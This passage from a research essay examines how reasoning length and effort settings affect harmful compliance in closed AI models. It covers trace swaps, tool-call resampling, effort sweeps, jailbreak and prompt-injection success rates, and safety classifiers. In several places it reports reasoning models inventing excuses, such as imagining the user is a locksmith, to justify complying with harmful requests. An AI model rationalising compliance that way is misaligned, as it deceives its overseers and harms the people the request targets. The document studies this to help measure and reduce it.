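This complicates the obvious way to estimate the effect of length from outside, which is to assign effort levels at random and divide the change in harmful compliance by the change in average trace length. If compliance falls from 30% to 24% while the average trace grows from 500 to 1,500 tokens, the estimate is a drop of 6 percentage points per 1,000 extra tokens. This instrumental-variable estimate is valid only if the effort setting affects compliance solely through trace length. If the words in the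 prompt also make the model more careful, the estimate includes their effect too.

A researcher could check this by changing length in a second way, leaving the effort level alone and adding a sentence that asks for more thorough reasoning. This also changes the prompt, but differently. If both methods gave about 6 points per 1,000 tokens, length would be a more plausible cause than if one gave 6 and the other gave 1.

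### Reasoning that outsiders can't read or edit

Anthropic has a separate model write the summaries of Claude's reasoning. If a summary includes an excuse for complying, such as imagining that the user is a locksmith, the full reasoning probably included it too. But a summary without an excuse is weak evidence that the reasoning had none, because the summarising model may have left it out. This makes it hard for outsiders to test loophole search by looking for excuses.

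Outsiders can't write the start of the trace either. Claude 4.6 and later models reject a prefill, text that a user supplies as the start of the model's reply. Some newer Claude models also return an error if a user changes the conversation before a piece of encrypted reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that such changes are a common technique in unauthorised distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs, especially its reasoning. The check applies to all API accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On four other models, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026. The check also prevents a useful experiment, in which a researcher would keep a trace fixed and change only the purpose the user stated before it.

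Tool calls leave a small opening. When a reasoning model calls outside software, it pauses, receives the result and carries on with the same response. A researcher could give the model a harmless lookup tool, keep everything up to the first call, and return the result in several versions:

- the result alone
- the result followed by the user's original request
- the result followed by 4,000 tokens of neutral text

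All three versions would share the same hidden reasoning up to the tool call, and sampling each version many times would show how often the model then refuses. But the model chooses when to call the tool, and it may never call it if it has already decided to refuse. It might also treat a request inside a tool result as a prompt injection.

Users can also leave out Claude's reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation, as long as no tool call is in progress. Comparing later answers with and without it would show whether the earlier reasoning still affects them. This test would remove the reasoning's content and length together, so it couldn't show which one mattered.

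Researchers can't use probes like those of Ri and colleagues on closed models, because the probes need the model's hidden states. They can sometimes train closed models, as Yeo and colleagues did when they trained GPT-4.1-mini, a chat model, to state the user's intent. But to test drift, they would have to control the length of the hidden reasoning during training, and GPT-4.1-mini doesn't write long reasoning traces.

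### Requested and consumed reasoning

Researchers who can only request an amount of reasoning need to check how much the model used, because the two amounts can be far apart, as *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, October 2026) shows. The paper tests whether more reasoning makes models less prone to cognitive biases such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards itself. It covers seven models from four families and 30 decision problems, each with a neutral version and a version designed to trigger a bias. It doesn't measure harmful compliance.

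Kraishan sent all 12,350 requests through OpenRouter, a gateway that offers many companies' models through one interface. The four models with adjustable limits on reasoning consumed these numbers of tokens on average:

| Model | Limit of 0 | Limit of 1,024 | Limit of 4,096 | Limit of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,188 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
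| Qwen3 reasoning model | 1,074 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

Raising the reasoning limit from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens made Claude reason about 42% longer and the other models only 2% to 9% longer. OpenAI's reasoning models accept only effort levels, so the OpenRouter gateway converted the token limits to effort levels, and all three positive limits produced almost the same amount of reasoning in GPT-5.1. The limits didn't restrict DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, which exceeded the 1,024-token limit in 79% and 52% of their responses, respectively.

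In a safety test, GPT-5.1's pattern could be mistaken for early commitment. Its refusal rate would probably be the same at all three limits, but only because the model had reasoned for the same length each time.

Even when the limit works, using it in place of the measured reasoning length can hide most of an effect. When the limit doubled three times, from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, Claude's reasoning grew by only about half a doubling, from 437 to 620 tokens. If each doubling of reasoning length lowered harmful compliance by 4 percentage points, compliance would fall by about 2 points. A researcher who divided that fall by the limit's three doublings would underestimate the effect per doubling by a factor of six. Detecting a fall from 30% to 28% would also take about 8,100 prompts at each limit, compared with 290 for a fall from 30% to 20%.

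### What more reasoning did to the biases

Kraishan scored each bias by how far the manipulation moved the model's average answer, as a share of the answer scale. If an anchor moves the average from option 5 to option 6.6 on an 11-point scale, the score is 0.16. The score is negative when the answer moves opposite to the direction expected of people.

The size of these shifts did not reliably fall in any of the four models as they used more reasoning. GPT-5.1's shifts grew slightly, but Kraishan points out that this effectively compares reasoning with no reasoning, because the model's three limits above zero all produced the same length of reasoning.

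The results for Claude are similar. On the logarithmic scale the analysis uses for token counts, the step from 0 to 437 tokens covers about 95% of the range from 0 to 620. Claude's score rose by 0.0029 per doubling, which is not statistically different from zero. The 95% interval for the change over the whole range runs from a fall of about 0.03 to a rise of about 0.09. For comparison, average scores in the other three families were between 0.24 and 0.30. Turning reasoning on is therefore unlikely to have reduced Claude's biases much, but the study provides little evidence about whether longer traces would.

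Kraishan also asked the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five questions that tested it, by 0.015 on average from a score of about 0.16. The effect is small and narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057). The method is still useful for closed models because outsiders can't edit a closed model's trace, but they can use a prompt to influence what it considers. In a refusal test, researchers could ask the model to state who owns the shed before it answers.

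### Effort sweeps on safety

The simplest safety test for a closed model is an effort sweep, which runs the same requests at several effort levels. In OpenAI's early sweep of o1-preview and o1-mini, attack success rates often fell as effort rose, but not for ambiguous harmful requests. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the overall success rate of prompt injections against the newer GPT-5.6-Terra on one benchmark fell from 19.4% at low effort to 17.6% at high effort.

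OpenAI lists six effort levels for the GPT-5.6 family, from none to max, so a sweep from low to high covers only part of the range. The largest changes could come at either end, where the model starts to reason at all or reasons for far longer than usual. Prompt-injection results also may not apply to plain harmful requests, where Wu and colleagues found that reasoning length had much less effect in open models.

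Developers also compare successive models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits new training techniques. Because the training changed, this comparison can't isolate the effect of longer reasoning, even if one model reasons for longer.

The tests can also change. In a September 2026 note to Astra's system card (the document that describes a model's safety tests), OpenAI says it has updated some of its alignment evaluations and gives Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. Anyone comparing effort levels using results published at different times should check that they come from the same version of the test.

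### The seven interventions on closed models

The table shows which of the previous section's interventions an outsider can carry out and names a test of each to build on.

| Intervention | Who can do it | Test to build on |
|---|---|---|
| State the purpose openly | Outsiders | Yeo and colleagues added statements of intent to attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, a closed chat model |
| Make the rule exact | Outsiders, within the developer's own rules | Zaremba and colleagues varied effort on closed o1 models, but the task changed with the rule |
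| Use neutral text of equal length | Outsiders in a prompt or tool result, only the developer in the trace | Redwood Research tested filler on Claude Opus 4.5 in mathematics |
| Condense the long trace | Only with the developer's help | Wang and Reid shortened open models' traces in mathematics |
| Repeat the request at the end | Outsiders in a tool result, otherwise only the developer | Wu, Xiong and colleagues repeated the input after an open model's trace |
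| Add safety training on long traces | Only with the developer's help | Balaji and colleagues trained open L1 models |
| Resample from successive points | Outsiders at the start or at a tool call, elsewhere only the developer | Ri and colleagues resampled around swings in open models' traces |

None of these tests applies the full intervention to a closed reasoning model, though developers may have run such experiments without publishing them.

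The first two rows are the most promising for outside researchers. If a closed model's harmful compliance changes with reasoning effort, they can repeat the sweep with the purpose stated, and again with the rule that excludes invented facts. The two repeats could help separate intent inference from loophole search without reasoning traces.

In the exact-rule test on a closed model, a researcher can add a rule to the prompt but can't remove the policies the model learned in training. If those policies already forbid the request, the model will refuse under both the vague rule and the exact one. The researcher therefore needs requests that the developer's policies leave open, such as general questions about locks.

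Separating the effect of the reasoning's content from the effect of the extra computation is harder. Outside researchers can add filler to the prompt, but it comes before the reasoning, so it adds computation without replacing any of the trace. Replacing the trace with a condensed version would be more informative, but outsiders have only the company's summary. That summary may include the model's decision, and outsiders can't insert it where the trace would have been.

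### Why open-model results may not carry over

Most of the detailed experiments on traces used open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Model size can reverse the effect of reasoning even within one family, as it did for the Qwen models in SafeRBench.

Safety training can matter even more. After Yong and Bach gave s1.1-7B a little safety training, it complied with harmful requests far less often but still wrote excuses for complying. A closed model with much more safety training might write excuses in its traces just as often, but they might hardly ever change its answers. A developer could also train hidden reasoning differently from reasoning that users see, and outsiders can't compare the results.

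An open-weight model isn't necessarily a good stand-in for closed models from the same company. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, responded to longer reasoning differently from the other three models that Ri and colleagues tested. We can't tell from this result whether OpenAI's closed models would respond like GPT-OSS-20B or like the other three.

Open and closed models seem to share some tendencies. In Kraishan's study, all seven models, open and closed, had average responses that ran opposite to people's on four biases and in the same direction as people's on anchoring. Open models can therefore be a fair guide to the direction of some behaviours in closed models. But these are average responses to the wording of a question, and they don't show that longer reasoning affects both kinds of model in the same way.

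A closed product can also include safeguards outside the model. OpenAI combines the model's own refusals with separate safety classifiers, so an outsider may be measuring the whole system. Suppose longer reasoning lowers the model's harmful compliance from 30% to 20%, and a classifier blocks 80% of the harmful answers regardless of the reasoning. The outsider would see a fall from 6% to 4%. Detecting that fall would take about 1,860 prompts per arm, and a smaller study could easily miss it and mistake the lack of a visible effect for early commitment.

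### What developers could publish

Developers can run every test in the table on their own models and could publish the results without releasing any reasoning text. Anthropic's stated concern about distillation is that others will train on Claude's reasoning, and refusal rates contain none of that reasoning.

The easiest results for a developer to publish are the average number of reasoning tokens at each effort level, how widely that number varied, and the rates of harmful compliance and over-refusal on the same requests. Outsiders can already collect much of this through the API, but only the developer can force exact lengths or turn off the separate classifiers.

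A developer could also report how often traces of each length contain a mention of a harmful purpose or an invented excuse, and how often the model complies when each is present or absent. These rates would help separate the content account from the compute account. People with access to the traces would need to check the labels, since the models Ri and colleagues used for labelling often produced conflicting labels.

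Trace swaps would help even more. A developer could take the traces that a model wrote at low and high effort and have it answer from each one under both settings. In this invented example, the developer publishes only four harmful-compliance rates:

| Effort setting when answering | Low-effort trace | High-effort trace |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 21% |
| High | 29% | 20% |

The trace accounts for 9 of the 10 points between the top-left and bottom-right cells, and the setting accounts for 1. This comparison would show how much of an apparent length effect comes from the words that the effort setting adds to the prompt. A trace moved to another setting is slightly off-policy, so the developer should also swap traces between two runs at the same setting. If those swaps also changed compliance, swapping itself would explain part of the difference. Condensing each high-effort trace would then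 help separate the effect of its content from the effect of its length.

Developers choose which results to publish, so readers may see only the favourable ones. Outside evaluators could reduce this problem by choosing the requests and the scoring rules in advance, having the developer run the experiment on its own servers, and publishing the totals whether or not they are favourable. The evaluators would need to inspect enough traces to confirm that the swaps and labels were correct, but the traces could stay inside the company.

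In September 2026, Anthropic committed to hosting embedded third-party evaluators, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. These evaluators could run the four-arm test on a current closed model if they are allowed to read raw traces, cut them and have the model continue. If they can only send prompts and read summaries, they would face the same limits as any other API user.
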